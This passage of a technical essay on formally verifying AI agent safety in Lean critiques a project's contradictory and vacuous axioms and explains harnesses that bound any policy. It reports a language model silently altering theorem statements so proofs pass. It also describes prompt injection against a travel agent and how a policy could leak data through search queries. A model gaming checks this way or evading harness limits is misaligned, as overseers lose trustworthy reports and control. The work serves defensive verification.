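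4. By `no_improvement_without_feedback`, the list of feedback in `after` has a member. But this list is empty.

The same argument in Lean is:

```lean
theorem contradiction : False := by
  obtain ⟨_, action, _⟩ := output_nondeterministic
  have h := no_improvement_without_feedback
    ⟨[], [], [], [], [], 0, 0⟩
    ⟨[⟨action.target, .document, 0, 0, []⟩], [], [], [], [], 0, 0⟩
    (by simp [structureImproved])
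  simp at h
```

An earlier version of the theory didn't have this contradiction. `structureImproved` was opaque then, so nobody could prove that it was true of any two worlds, and the axiom would have held if it was false of all of them. The project later defined it, which made step 3 possible and exposed a mistake that had been in the axiom all along. The corresponding axiom about processes, `no_process_improvement_without_feedback`, has the same form, but `processImproved` is still opaque. A similar definition would probably lead to a similar contradiction.

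The project's notes also say that `no_improvement_without_feedback` cannot be derived from the definitions. This is correct if the theory is consistent, because the statement's negation follows if at least one structure identifier exists.

### What remains of the 488 theorems?

Lean's kernel would still accept all 488 proofs, and the count of zero `sorry` would still be correct. But someone could also prove the negation of each theorem from these axioms, so showing that a statement follows from the axioms as a whole is no longer informative. A reader has to check which axioms each proof uses.

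Some theorems are unaffected because they use none of the project's axioms. For instance, the project proves by checking each case that documents have the lowest priority among its five kinds of structure. But `improvement_requires_observability` and `d3_observability_precedes_improvement` lose their value completely, because they have the same formula as `no_improvement_without_feedback` and can be refuted in the same way.

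Even apart from the contradictions, the number of theorems was a poor measure of content. The project's own list of proof methods for its principles has 14 entries and describes ten of them as a direct application of a single earlier statement. One theorem, that a feasible strategy for a task stays within its limits, appears three times under different names. One of these versions represents the principle that the order of verification matters, although its formula contains no ordering.

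A list of the axioms behind each theorem is more useful. *From Agents to Axioms* describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory. It reports 412 theorems and lemmas and gives the axioms behind 107 showcase results. Its workflow blocks machine-written changes that fail an axiom audit. Such an audit would show which theorems depend on `no_improvement_without_feedback`, but a person or another tool would still have to notice that the axiom is false.

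### Every record or every reachable state?

Many of these faults arise because the axioms are meant to describe states that the system could be in, but they apply to every record of type `World`, including impossible ones. This makes it too easy to prove that some suitable world exists, as with `session_bounded`, and it makes claims about all worlds too strong, as with `no_improvement_without_feedback`.

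The axiom `resource_finite` shows both effects. It states that the resources allocated in any world total at most a fixed number, `globalResourceBound`. The project deliberately chose one limit for all worlds, because the claim that each world has its own limit would be trivial. But the stronger claim is false of the type `World`. If there is at least one resource identifier, one can define a world with a single allocation that exceeds the limit by one, which contradicts the axiom. The project needs an intermediate claim, that one limit holds for all the worlds that can actually arise.

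To express this, one can define which worlds are reachable:

```lean
inductive Reaches : World → World → Prop
  | refl (w : World) : Reaches w w
  | step {u v w : World} : Reaches u v → Step v w → Reaches u w

def Reachable (w : World) : Prop :=
  ∃ start, Initial start ∧ Reaches start w
```

`Initial` describes the worlds in which the system can start, and `Step` describes everything that can happen next. `Reaches u w` means that zero or more steps lead from `u` to `w`. `Step` should include the project's valid transitions and events that are not agent actions, such as a timeout or a power cut.

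In the repaired version of `resource_finite`, the limit holds in every reachable world, so an impossible record no longer refutes it. A counterexample would have to show how the system could allocate more than the limit, which the builders would want to know.

The repaired `no_improvement_without_feedback` should require `Reaches w w'`, so that `w'` comes after `w`, in addition to requiring that both worlds be reachable. Suppose a document exists on Monday and somebody deletes it on Tuesday. Monday's world contains a document that Tuesday's lacks, so by the project's definition going from Tuesday to Monday is an improvement. Without the added condition, the axiom would require feedback from no earlier than Tuesday and no later than Monday, which is impossible.

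This removes the contradiction in the previous example, because the theory doesn't establish that a step leads from the empty world to the world with a document. But the repaired axiom is probably still false of real projects. An agent that creates a file before anyone has given feedback would be a counterexample, since the definition counts any new file as an improvement, even a useless one. Reachability makes the axiom a claim about the system, but the claim still needs a better definition of improvement to be plausible.

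An alternative is to build the conditions into the type, as the project did for context windows. This works for conditions on a single world, such as the limit on allocations, but not for claims about how one world develops into another, such as the claim that sessions end.

Reachability would not fix every axiom. The dependency table would still contain a false entry, and `session_no_shared_state` would still allow one session to read another's passwords.

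### "Can end" and "ends on every run"

We can use reachability to restate session boundedness in at least two ways. The type `World` allows a session to be listed as both terminated and active, so let `Ended s w` mean that the world `w` lists session `s` as terminated and not as active.

```lean
def CanEnd (s : SessionId) (w : World) : Prop :=
  ∃ w', Reaches w w' ∧ Ended s w'

def EndsOnEveryRun (s : SessionId) (w : World) : Prop :=
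  ∀ run : Nat → World,
    run 0 = w → (∀ n, Step (run n) (run (n + 1))) →
    ∃ n, Ended s (run n)
```

`CanEnd` is the smallest repair of the project's axiom, since it only adds that `w'` must be reachable from `w`. It means that the session has some way to end, while `EndsOnEveryRun` means that the session ends whatever happens.

For example, an agent might keep checking whether a test has finished. After each check, either it checks again or its user presses the stop button. `CanEnd` is true of this session because the user can always press the button. `EndsOnEveryRun` is false because the session continues indefinitely if the test never finishes and the user has gone home. Someone who wants to keep control of an agent may be satisfied with `CanEnd`, provided that a person has a working way to end the session, but someone who wants to limit the bill needs `EndsOnEveryRun`.

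An intermediate possibility is that a session ends with probability 1, even though it is logically possible for it never to end. This is the case if the session has at least a one in ten chance of ending after each turn, whatever happened before. The chance that it is still running after 100 turns is then at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But this is a strong assumption, because an agent stuck in a loop may become less likely to stop the longer it continues.

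The definition of `EndsOnEveryRun` also has a gap, because it covers only infinite runs. A system that freezes has no further steps and so no infinite run, which means a frozen session counts as ending on every run even though it never ended. Treating the passage of time as a step closes this gap, since something can then always happen next. But it also allows a run in which only time passes, and the session doesn't end in that run unless something ends it at a particular time.

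A deadline solves this problem. The condition is that in every reachable world whose time is past the session's deadline, the session has ended:

```lean
∀ w, Reachable w → deadline s < w.time → Ended s w
```

This has the practical advantage that observing one session still running after its deadline would refute it. No finite observation could refute `EndsOnEveryRun`, because a session that has run for a year might still end tomorrow.

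The deadline works only if time moves forward. None of the printed axioms guarantees this, since `structure_accumulates` prevents the epoch from going down but doesn't restrict the time. In the project's model, an agent could take infinitely many steps at time 5 and never reach a deadline at time 6. A step limit would prevent this, because a counter that starts at 100 and goes down by one at each step allows only 100 steps. But an agent waiting for a tool to respond takes no steps, and a step limit alone would let it wait forever, so a harness that has to end every session needs both a step limit and a deadline.

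## What can be proved when the transition function is opaque?

A step limit ends sessions only if some part of the system enforces it, and proving that it is enforced requires a definition of that part. The Agent Manifesto leaves its whole transition relation, `canTransition`, opaque. A proof cannot use an opaque constant's definition, so anything proved about one would also hold for any other constant of the same type.

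### Two ways to fill in the same function

One example is a session with two states, running and ended, and a function that gives the next state. A function is simpler than a relation here because every state has exactly one successor.

```lean
inductive State where
  | running
  | ended
  deriving Inhabited

-- The state after n steps of a session that starts out running
def after (next : State → State) : Nat → State
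  | 0 => .running
  | n + 1 => next (after next n)

def Bounded (next : State → State) : Prop :=
  ∃ n, after next n = .ended

theorem stops : Bounded (fun _ => .ended) := ⟨1, rfl⟩

theorem loops : ¬ Bounded (fun s => s) := by
  intro ⟨n, h⟩
  have stuck : ∀ k, after (fun s => s) k = .running := by
    intro k
    induction k with
    | zero => rfl
    | succ k ih => exact ih
  cases (stuck n).symm.trans h
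```

`Bounded next` means the session ends after some number of steps. The function in `stops` sends every state to `ended`, so the session ends after one step. The function in `loops` returns every state unchanged, so a running session never ends.

If `nextState` is declared as `opaque nextState : State → State`, session boundedness can be neither proved nor refuted, assuming Lean's logic is consistent. A proof of `Bounded nextState` couldn't use the definition of `nextState`, so replacing the name with a variable throughout would give a proof that `Bounded f` holds for every function `f`, and `loops` is a counterexample. In the same way, a proof of `¬ Bounded nextState` would show that `Bounded f` fails for every `f`, which `stops` contradicts.

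Axioms about `nextState` narrow the choice to the functions that satisfy them. An axiom that ended sessions stay ended, for example, wouldn't help us choose between the two functions, because both satisfy it. A set of axioms leaves a question open if two ways of filling in the opaque constants make all the axioms true but give different answers.

The same test works for other opaque constants. The Agent Manifesto Project has an axiom, `capability_risk_coscaling`, that an agent's exposure to risk is greater in any world where it has more possible actions. Both quantities are opaque functions. The axiom is true if risk equals the number of possible actions, and false if a perfect sandbox keeps risk at zero while the number of actions varies. The definitions therefore neither prove nor refute it. The project's first principle, that autonomy and vulnerability grow together, is a theorem with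 the same formula as the axiom, and its entire proof is the axiom's name. The theorem gives no evidence against a perfect sandbox, because the axiom already assumes there isn't one.

Proofs about an opaque relation can still be useful because they can extend an assumption about one step to runs of any length. For instance, the project takes as an axiom that no transition lowers the epoch, then proves by induction that no chain of transitions lowers it. The assumption about a single step still has to be justified separately.

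### A system that never moves

Three of the Agent Manifesto's axioms prohibit transitions that remove structures after a session has terminated, lower the epoch, or make another session's possible actions impossible. All three are vacuously true if `canTransition` is false for all agents, actions and worlds, because then no transition happens. So nobody can prove from prohibitions alone that an agent ever does anything, including responding to a stop button.

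The project also has axioms asserting that some transitions exist. `output_nondeterministic` requires an action with two possible outcomes, and `resource_revocable` requires, for every allocation, a transition that removes it. A third, `confidence_is_self_description`, requires an action with two possible outcomes that have the same result but different stated confidence. These axioms rule out the frozen system, but they require very little activity. Suppose a transition is possible between two worlds exactly when they have the same structures and the same epoch, and an agent's stated confidence depends on the time. All six axioms are true of this system, in which time can pass and permissions can lapse but no agent ever writes or changes a document. Ruling it out would take an axiom about useful activity, such as that an agent with permission to write can add a document.

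A similar gap can let unsafe actions through. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a harness that runs a tool call only if the agent supplies a proof that the call respects an agreed contract. Each tool has a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting in state s, may pass through state s′. Writing C for the contract's constraints, the agent has to prove two things:

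- for every s′, if D(i, s, s′) then C(s′);
- there is at least one s′ such that D(i, s, s′).

Without the second condition, a call that the model didn't cover would trivially satisfy the first, and the harness would run it although nobody had shown anything about its effects. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that the second condition doesn't guarantee that the call finishes, because D also describes the states of a call that never returns.

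### An opaque harness or an opaque policy?

`canTransition` combines the policy, the harness and everything beneath them in one unknown relation. If the harness is opaque, its limits have to be axioms. But an agent's builders usually write the harness, or can at least read its code. The policy is much harder to describe because it is usually a neural network with billions of parameters. It therefore makes sense to define the harness in full and leave only the policy opaque.

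When the policy is opaque, a theorem must hold for every possible policy. This is an advantage because the theorem then covers the current model, next year's model and a model that an attacker has manipulated into trying to evade its limits.

An author can also make a harness opaque by accident. The Lean Language Reference explains that Lean requires a proof that a recursive function terminates, unless the function is opaque to the kernel. The main loop of a harness is naturally recursive, and without a limit it may run forever. Marking it `partial` removes the need for the termination proof, but then almost nothing about the loop can be proved. If each pass uses up part of a budget, the author can prove that the loop terminates and keep its definition available for other proofs.

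The policy can be left opaque deliberately. In a discussion among Lean users, Henrik Böving (2024) describes the `extern` annotation, which makes the compiler replace a Lean function with one written in C. The same name could then stand for an unknown function in the proofs and for a call to a language model in the running program. The random seed would have to be one of the inputs, because a Lean function always gives the same output for the same input.

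### A budget that no policy can exceed

Suppose a session starts with a budget of 5 units, and every action costs a positive whole number of units. The policy proposes an action. If the remaining budget covers the cost, the harness carries out the action and subtracts the cost. Otherwise it refuses and leaves the budget unchanged. The claim is that no policy can take more than 5 actions.

Let n be the number of actions taken so far and b the remaining budget. We prove by induction on the number of proposals that n + b ≤ 5:

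1. At the start, n + b = 0 + 5 = 5.
2. If the harness carries out an action with cost c, then n increases by 1 and b decreases by c. Since c is at least 1, the sum n + b does not increase.
3. If the harness refuses, neither number changes.

The harness never lets b fall below 0, so n ≤ 5.

The proof doesn't use anything about how the policy chooses. Whether it plans ahead, reacts to earlier results or picks at random, its proposals up to any moment have a list of costs. Proving the claim for every list therefore proves it for every policy:

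```lean
-- The number of actions taken, given the budget
-- and the costs of the proposals in order
def taken : Nat → List Nat → Nat
  | _, [] => 0
  | b, c :: cs =>
    if 1 ≤ c ∧ c ≤ b then taken (b - c) cs + 1 else taken b cs

theorem taken_le (cs : List Nat) : ∀ b, taken b cs ≤ b := by
  induction cs with
  | nil => intro b; simp [taken]
  | cons c cs ih =>
    intro b
    simp only [taken]
    split
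    · have := ih (b - c)
      omega
    · exact ih b

example : taken 5 [2, 2, 2] = 2 := by decide
```

The last line checks a run in which the policy proposes three actions that cost 2 each:

| Proposal | Cost | Budget before | Decision | Budget after | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | carry out | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | carry out | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | refuse | 1 | 2 |

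The policy could still take one action with cost 1. It can reach the maximum of 5 actions only if every action costs 1.

The minimum cost is essential. Without it, a policy could propose actions costing 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 and so on, halving the cost each time. The total would never exceed 5, but the number of actions would have no limit.

The theorem also doesn't establish session boundedness, because it doesn't limit the number of refusals. With 1 unit left, a policy could endlessly propose an action with cost 2. To bound the session, the harness could end it at the first refusal, which would allow at most six proposals. It could instead charge for every proposal, which is realistic because each call to a language model costs money.

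### What the budget proof still assumes

`taken` is a definition in a Lean file. For the result to apply to a running agent, at least three assumptions about the rest of the system have to be true:

- **Costs are charged.** The harness has to know before an action starts how much it could cost. Ciliberto and colleagues use an upper bound on a call's cost, which must hold even while the call is waiting for a response or after it has failed. The harness also has to charge for one action before checking the next. Otherwise two actions costing 3 each could both pass the check against a budget of 5. An action that starts a second agent with a fresh budget would escape the limit altogether.
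- **The refusal is enforced.** An agent with its own network connection and password could call a paid service directly, without going through the harness.
- **No single action hangs.** Five actions can last for ever if one of them never returns, so each action needs a time limit that something outside it enforces.

None of these assumptions is about the policy, so a team can change models without gathering new evidence for them, as long as the agent is isolated. Ciliberto and colleagues show that if an agent can act outside the harness, what can happen during a tool call depends on which agent is running. An assumption about an email tool, for instance, would then also have to cover an agent that deletes messages while the tool is reading them.

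### Which properties can hold for every policy?

A harness can guarantee a property for every policy if it can tell before each action whether the action might violate the property, and if refusing is always safe. Such properties include limits on actions and spending, and permissions, such as a rule that an agent may write only to one folder.

Rules about data flow can work the same way. A harness might refuse all outgoing messages once a session has read a customer's file. The harness can then guarantee that no message leaves the session after that point, even if the policy would have hidden the customer's data in a harmless-looking email. But the rule has to cover every tool that sends information out. If web searches are still allowed, the policy can put the data in a search query.

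A theorem about all policies cannot guarantee that a harness will produce correct answers, because one possible policy answers "7" to every question. If a program can check answers, the harness can withhold the wrong ones. For example, it could accept a proposed factorisation only after multiplying the factors and confirming that the product is the original number. No wrong factorisation would get through, but a policy that never finds a correct one would still produce nothing. Similarly, no harness can guarantee that an agent will finish its task, because some possible policies never do.

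Good intentions can't be proved either, for a different reason. Two policies can make the same proposals with different aims, and a harness that checks only the proposals cannot distinguish them. It can still prevent some of the harm that bad intentions would cause. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a travel agent receives an email with instructions to send a family's passport to an unapproved address. The harness rejects the call because the address is unapproved, without detecting that the email is an attack. However, it would allow a manipulated agent to book the worst trip that the contract permits.

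### Contracts and over-approximation

Stronger results need some information about the opaque part. One way to supply it is a contract, a condition on the policy that the theorem takes as a hypothesis. To prove that an agent repairs a program within its budget, one might assume that the policy proposes a correct repair among its first five actions, each using one unit of the budget. The theorem would hold for every policy that meets this condition.

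How much a contract helps depends on how it can be checked. If the condition is that each proposal names an existing file, the harness can check this and reject any proposal that fails, so the condition need not be an assumption about the policy. The builders can test on past tasks whether a correct repair appears among the first five actions, but those tests don't prove that one will appear on the next task. Including this claim in the contract also comes close to assuming the result.

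Another approach is over-approximation, which replaces the unknown part with a relation that allows everything it might do, and possibly more. Let E(s, s′) mean that the real system can go from s to s′, and let D(s, s′) mean that the model allows this. The proof combines two facts:

- if E(s, s′) then D(s, s′);
- if D(s, s′) then s′ is safe.

So every state the real system can reach in one step is safe. The proof assistant can check the second fact, but the first needs evidence about the real system.

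Email is a good example, because a message might arrive, fail or arrive only in part. Let Sent(s) be the set of pairs of a document and a recipient for which some disclosure has happened by state s. Ciliberto and colleagues model sending document d to recipient r by

Sent(s) ⊆ Sent(s′) ⊆ Sent(s) ∪ {(d, r)}.

The model allows the disclosure to have happened or not, and doesn't require knowing how the mail server works. If the contract permits only disclosures from a fixed list, it is enough to check that the disclosure (d, r) is on the list. But the model would be wrong if the server also forwarded a copy to somebody else.

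A model that allows more behaviors is easier to justify, but fewer results can be proved from it. The `taken` function lets the policy propose any list of costs, so the budget result needs no assumption about the policy. That result would no longer hold if the harness could also do anything. A model that is too broad can also make a proof fail because it includes a dangerous run that could never happen in the real system.

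Over-approximation works for claims about every run, since the model allows all the real runs, but not for claims that some run exists. The model may contain a run in which a person stops the agent even if the real system has no such run. Every over-approximation of steps also covers a system that takes no steps at all. Proving that an agent can do something therefore requires a model containing only steps that are known to be possible.

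### Probabilities instead of guarantees

When a harness doesn't enforce a property, one can try to estimate how often the property fails. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a policy that chooses at random among the transitions its architecture allows. Each run leaves a trace, a sequence of pairs that record what the agent perceived and what it did. The policy and the environment together determine the probability of each possible trace.

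A real agent has too many configurations to list, so the method groups them into finitely many abstract states. If every choice in the environment has a known probability, the result is a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current state. If some choices have no known probability, the result is a Markov decision process, for which one can calculate the worst case over all ways of making those choices.

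Their example is an agent that has to book a flight to London for under $500. In the simplest design, it collects the destination, date and budget, asks the user to confirm, and then books. One can ask how likely the agent is to book without confirmation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that once it has the details it asks for confirmation 98% of the time, asks for the details again 1% of the time, and books at once in the remaining 1%. The probability x of an unconfirmed booking satisfies

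x = 0.01 + 0.01x,

so x is about 1.01%. Now suppose that a search result may contain hidden text that raises the chance of booking at once to 20%, and that nobody knows how often this happens. In the worst case the text is always there. The equation becomes x = 0.2 + 0.01x, and x is about 20.2%.

If the harness never allows a booking before confirmation, the probability of one is 0 for every policy and doesn't need to be estimated. Koohestani and colleagues likewise separate the transitions an architecture allows from the probabilities with which a policy chooses among them. They also stress that a checkable model doesn't make the agent safe by construction.

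The allowed transitions depend on the agent's memory. With a fixed amount of memory, the possible traces form a regular language, which a finite-state machine can recognise. An agent with unlimited files that it can read and rewrite can behave like a general-purpose computer, and then no algorithm can answer every question about which states it will reach. Several agents with fixed memories can together do the same if they share an unlimited file store. Step limits, token budgets and storage quotas make automatic checking possible again, so they also make other properties easier to analyse.

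The probabilities are harder to justify than the transitions. Koohestani and colleagues note that they can change over time, and that the text in a model's prompt acts as additional memory, which the abstract states may leave out. Their conditions also have a gap, because they require configurations in the same abstract state to allow the same transitions, but not with the same probabilities. For example, an agent might use two actions equally often but repeat its last action 90% of the time. Both actions are always possible, so the condition permits a model with a single abstract state. But a Markov chain with one state and equal chances for the two actions would repeat the last action only 50% of the time. The condition determines which traces are possible, but a claim about their probabilities also requires configurations in the same abstract state to have the same transition probabilities.

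Recorded runs can supply both the states and the estimates. *Automata from Agent Traces*, a 2026 paper, combines many runs into one finite-state machine. On twelve public datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states and replayed held-out runs with a fitness of at least 0.997, where 1 is a perfect replay. This suggests that the ordinary behaviour of these agents has a fairly simple structure. But a machine built from past runs may not be an over-approximation, because it can omit actions that are possible but were never recorded. A harness can still refuse such an action if its rules cover it.

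## How can a set of axioms be tested before it is relied on?

Lean accepted the Agent Manifesto's contradictory axioms without a warning. An author can find many such faults before relying on a set of axioms. The most conclusive method is to build a system in which all the axioms are true. This is easier if the author lists the assumptions as conditions a system has to meet, instead of declaring them as axioms.

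### Assumptions as fields of a structure

A structure in Lean is a record type whose fields can hold proofs as well as data. This one describes a system whose sessions use up a count as they run:

```lean
structure SessionSystem where
  State : Type
  start : State
  Step : State → State → Prop
  left : State → Nat
  moves : ∃ t, Step start t
  lowers : ∀ s t, Step s t → left t < left s
```

The main assumption is `lowers`. The fields `start` and `moves` exclude systems with no states or no steps, which would satisfy `lowers` trivially. A theorem can then cover every system of this type:

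```lean
theorem no_endless_run (M : SessionSystem) (run : Nat → M.State)
    (h : ∀ n, M.Step (run n) (run (n + 1))) : False := by
  have bound : ∀ n, M.left (run n) + n ≤ M.left (run 0) := by
    intro n
    induction n with
    | zero => omega
    | succ n ih =>
      have := M.lowers _ _ (h n)
      omega
  have := bound (M.left (run 0) + 1)
  omega
```

After n steps the count has fallen by at least n, so no run can have more steps than the count it started with. A satisfying instance is a value of the type:

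```lean
def countdown : SessionSystem where
  State := Nat
  start := 100
  Step := fun (s t : Nat) => s = t + 1
  left := fun (s : Nat) => s
  moves := ⟨99, rfl⟩
  lowers := fun (s t : Nat) (h : s = t + 1) => show t < s by omega
```

Adding a field that requires every state to have a next state would again conflict with `lowers`, because following the next states from `start` would give an endless run. But without `start` and `moves`, a system with no states would meet every condition, so the author might not notice the conflict.

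*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) uses this method for a theory of human action. It bundles its axioms in a type class, a structure whose instances Lean can look up automatically. The class has five types of object, such as actors and ends, and six basic relations. The accompanying Lean file constructs concrete "Crusoe" instances to show that the axioms are consistent.

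As with hypotheses, a contradiction among the fields of a structure would undermine only the theorems about that structure. A project could move 55 axioms into a structure so that `#print axioms` no longer listed them, but its theorems would still depend on them. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026), a formalisation in decision theory, points out that its theorems have hypotheses that appear in their statements but not in the list of axioms.

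### A system that fails the condition

An instance doesn't show that an assumption rules anything out. For that, the author can give a system that fails it:

```lean
theorem polling_fails (left : Nat → Nat) :
    ¬ ∀ s t : Nat, s = t → left t < left s :=
  fun h => Nat.lt_irrefl _ (h 0 0 rfl)
```

This system models a session that keeps checking for a result and returns to the same state each time. No count assigned to its states makes `lowers` true.

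*Lean-Verified Handshake* gives one example that satisfies an assumption about AI agents and one that does not. It concerns the Stag Hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone does worst. For example, two players might each get 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. A player who doubts that the other will cooperate may defect to be safe.

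The proposed remedy is a wrapper that requires each agent to make a binding attestation of either "Cooperate" or "Defect". One effective wrapper makes both agents cooperate if both attest "Cooperate", and otherwise makes both defect. An agent that attests "Cooperate" then gets 4 if the other does too and 2 otherwise, while an agent that attests "Defect" always gets 2. The paper proves that attesting "Cooperate" is never worse than attesting "Defect" in any game with this ordering of payoffs, and extends the result to more than two players.

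The result requires an oracle whose attestations match what the agents intend, because an agent could otherwise attest "Cooperate" and then defect. The formalisation states this requirement in a type class called `TrustedOracle`, constructs one oracle that meets it and proves that another does not. This shows that the requirement is consistent and rules out some oracles. It does not show that anyone can build such an oracle in practice, and the paper only sketches how secure hardware and digital credentials might help.

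A non-instance is more informative if it is a failure that people worry about. The shared quota is a non-instance of the Agent Manifesto's `session_no_shared_state`, but testing the axiom against the leaked password case would have exposed the axiom's main gap.

### Searching for counterexamples

Building these systems by hand can be laborious, but software can do some of the searching. Nitpick, which comes with Isabelle, looks for a small system in which a statement is false. It gives each type a few elements and translates the statement into a problem in true-or-false variables for a solver. It can also look for a system in which given conditions are true, which is a candidate satisfying instance. Since Nitpick can assign meanings to undefined names, it suits axioms about an unknown transition relation.

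Plausible, a tool for Lean, tests a statement on random values. It needs a way to compute whether the statement is true of those values, so it can't test an axiom about an opaque relation such as `canTransition`.

Random tests that find no counterexample may be only weak evidence for a claim. Suppose a random tester picks two numbers below 100 to test the mistyped claim "if s = t + 1, then s < t". The condition s = t + 1 holds for only 99 of the 10,000 possible pairs, so about 99% of the tests cannot expose the error. The false claim in the Agent Manifesto's dependency table concerns one pair out of 2,209, and 100 random tests would have about a 4% chance of finding it, so it would be better to test every pair.

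Counterexamples can also correct the informal source. Patel, Arturi and colleagues (2026), in *Lea*, describe a tool that formalises theorems from a mathematical paper as its authors write it. The tool marks a theorem "disproved" when a search has found a counterexample and Lean has checked the refutation. In their example, the refutation showed that the paper was missing a hypothesis.

### Trying to derive a contradiction

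Another test is to try to prove `False` from the assumptions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a language model doing this with a competition problem about a repeating sequence of letters. The formal version of "minimal period" implied that the sequence did not repeat with period 0. But every sequence does, since shifting it by zero places changes nothing. The model derived `False` from this hypothesis, and the rest of the problem followed from that.

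*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) automates a similar test. It replaces a theorem's conclusion with an opaque proposition and checks whether the old proof still compiles:

```lean
opaque VacQ : Prop

example (P : Prop) (ends : P) (runs : ¬ P) : VacQ :=
  absurd ends runs
```

The file doesn't define `VacQ`, so a proof of it almost certainly relies on contradictory hypotheses. The researchers added the check after an error in a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, two functions used in optics. A translation of the formal statement back into English had seemed faithful, but two of the statement's hypotheses contradicted each other. The check tests only one proof, so it can miss a contradiction that this proof doesn't use but another could use to derive anything.

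Researchers can also run a more open-ended search by having an AI agent attack the assumptions. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) formalises a proof in geometry that at first took several published results as hypotheses. The researchers gave an agent running GPT-6 Astra several hours to find a counterexample to one of these results, or to prove a stronger theorem than they thought possible. It did not prove the stronger theorem, but it found that two of the assumed results contained false claims. One accurately formalised a mistake in the literature, and the other differed from its source. A search only for a proof of `False` might have missed both, since the researchers say that deriving a formal contradiction from these mistakes would not have been easy. They then replaced the assumed results, one by one, with proofs in Lean.

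### Vacuity detection in model checking

Engineers who verify hardware have dealt with trivially true statements since the 1990s. They often use a model checker, a program that determines whether a model of a system has a given property. For example, a model has the property "every request is eventually followed by a grant" if nobody in it ever sends a request.

Ilan Beer and colleagues described a way to detect such cases in 1997, by changing part of the property and checking whether the result changes. If replacing "a grant" with something impossible leaves the property above true, the model contains no requests. Beer and colleagues found that typically 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, according to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010).

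Their method covered a limited class of properties. Kupferman and Vardi extended it to a much richer logic in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003). Both methods can also produce an "interesting witness", such as a run that contains a request and satisfies the property.

The same test would help with the earlier deadline condition, that a session has ended in every reachable world later than its deadline. An author can replace "has ended" with `False` and try to prove the resulting condition. If the proof succeeds, no reachable world is later than the deadline, perhaps because the model's clock never moves. An interesting witness would be a reachable world where the deadline has passed and the session has ended.

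Some checks on Lean statements test only their form. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of formalised algebra problems, uses text patterns to flag statements such as `∃ x, True`. These patterns would not catch the Agent Manifesto's `session_bounded`, which has several conditions after the quantifier and is trivial only because one can write down a record that meets them.

Harnesses have similar problems with their own checks. For example, a harness that accepts an agent's work when every test in a folder passes would also accept it when the folder is empty. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that vacuity detection is largely automatic for the properties used in model checking, but no equivalent exists for the commands and test suites most harnesses rely on.

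### Axiom audits at every build

A project that has tested its assumptions can still acquire new ones by accident. To prevent this, the build can compare the output of `#print axioms` with an expected list:

```lean
/-- info: 'two_steps' depends on axioms: [step_down] -/
#guard_msgs in
#print axioms two_steps
```

`#guard_msgs` reports an error if the output differs from the comment above it. If a later change made `two_steps` depend on another axiom, the build would fail. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, which appears to describe the same development as the Handshake paper, applies this check to all 56 of its declarations and permits only Lean's standard axioms.

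The workflow in *From Agents to Axioms* also audits machine-written changes. During a run of about 62 hours in May 2026, AI agents opened 67 requests to change the library, of which the project merged 60 and closed or replaced 7. The project publishes axiom lists for 107 of its 412 theorems and lemmas. These lists also cover any results that the 107 use, but a lemma that none of them uses could rest on an axiom the lists don't show. *An Explicit Counterexample to Tsirelson's Problem via a Linear System Game* (2026) uses a stricter check, a script that fails if any theorem in the project depends on a non-standard axiom.

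An audit catches non-standard axioms that stand in for missing proofs, each of which *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) calls "a sorry renamed to look principled". A theorem that passes the audit can still be conditional. The Handshake theorems pass, for example, but anyone who applies them to real agents has to trust the oracle.

An audit also cannot detect a wrong definition. The Agent Manifesto's seven claims about measurable quality would pass an audit because they follow from a definition that every function satisfies. Only people reading the definitions can catch such errors, and a project can make this easier. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) identifies ten definitions that all its results depend on and restates them in one file for readers to start with. The compiler checks that each restatement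 agrees with the original.

### Proofs written by language models

Checking theorem statements is more important when a language model writes the proofs. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), the most worrying behaviour was a model silently changing statements to make them easier to prove. The researchers noticed one such change only when they reached the main theorem, which needed the original statement. If the model had changed the main theorem itself, no later proof would have exposed the change.

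Telling a model not to change a theorem is weaker than checking that it hasn't. *LLM2Cert* (2026) computes a hash of the theorem before a model starts work, and accepts a proof only if the hash is unchanged and the axioms are standard. A hash of the theorem's text alone would not reveal a change to a definition that the theorem uses. For example, if someone redefined `Ended` to be true of every session, "every session has ended by its deadline" would keep its wording but become trivially true.

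The Lean Language Reference recommends the tool comparator for proofs that may be deliberately misleading, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. The user writes the theorem and its definitions in a trusted "challenge" file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, rechecks it outside the sandbox, and checks that it proves the statement in the challenge file. *A trace costs one quantifier* (2026) includes a challenge file that imports only Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, so a reader can see what the main theorem means without reading the project's proofs.

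Even then, people still have to judge the challenge itself. Patel and colleagues' tool has a final status, "audited", which only a person can set. The status is tied to a hash of the source text, the Lean file and every project file it imports, and it disappears if any of them changes. Patel and colleagues also report that LeanMarathon, another system for formalising mathematics, once produced work that passed every structural check but established nothing mathematically.

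### Can the checker be wrong?

All these tests rely on Lean's own checking, and some proofs rely on much more of Lean than others. The tactic `native_decide` proves a statement by compiling it and running the result, which is fast but requires trusting the compiler as well. Before Lean 4.29, such proofs depended on the general axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`. Each computation now has its own axiom, and *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) explains that this lets a user jump from the axiom to the tactic that added it.

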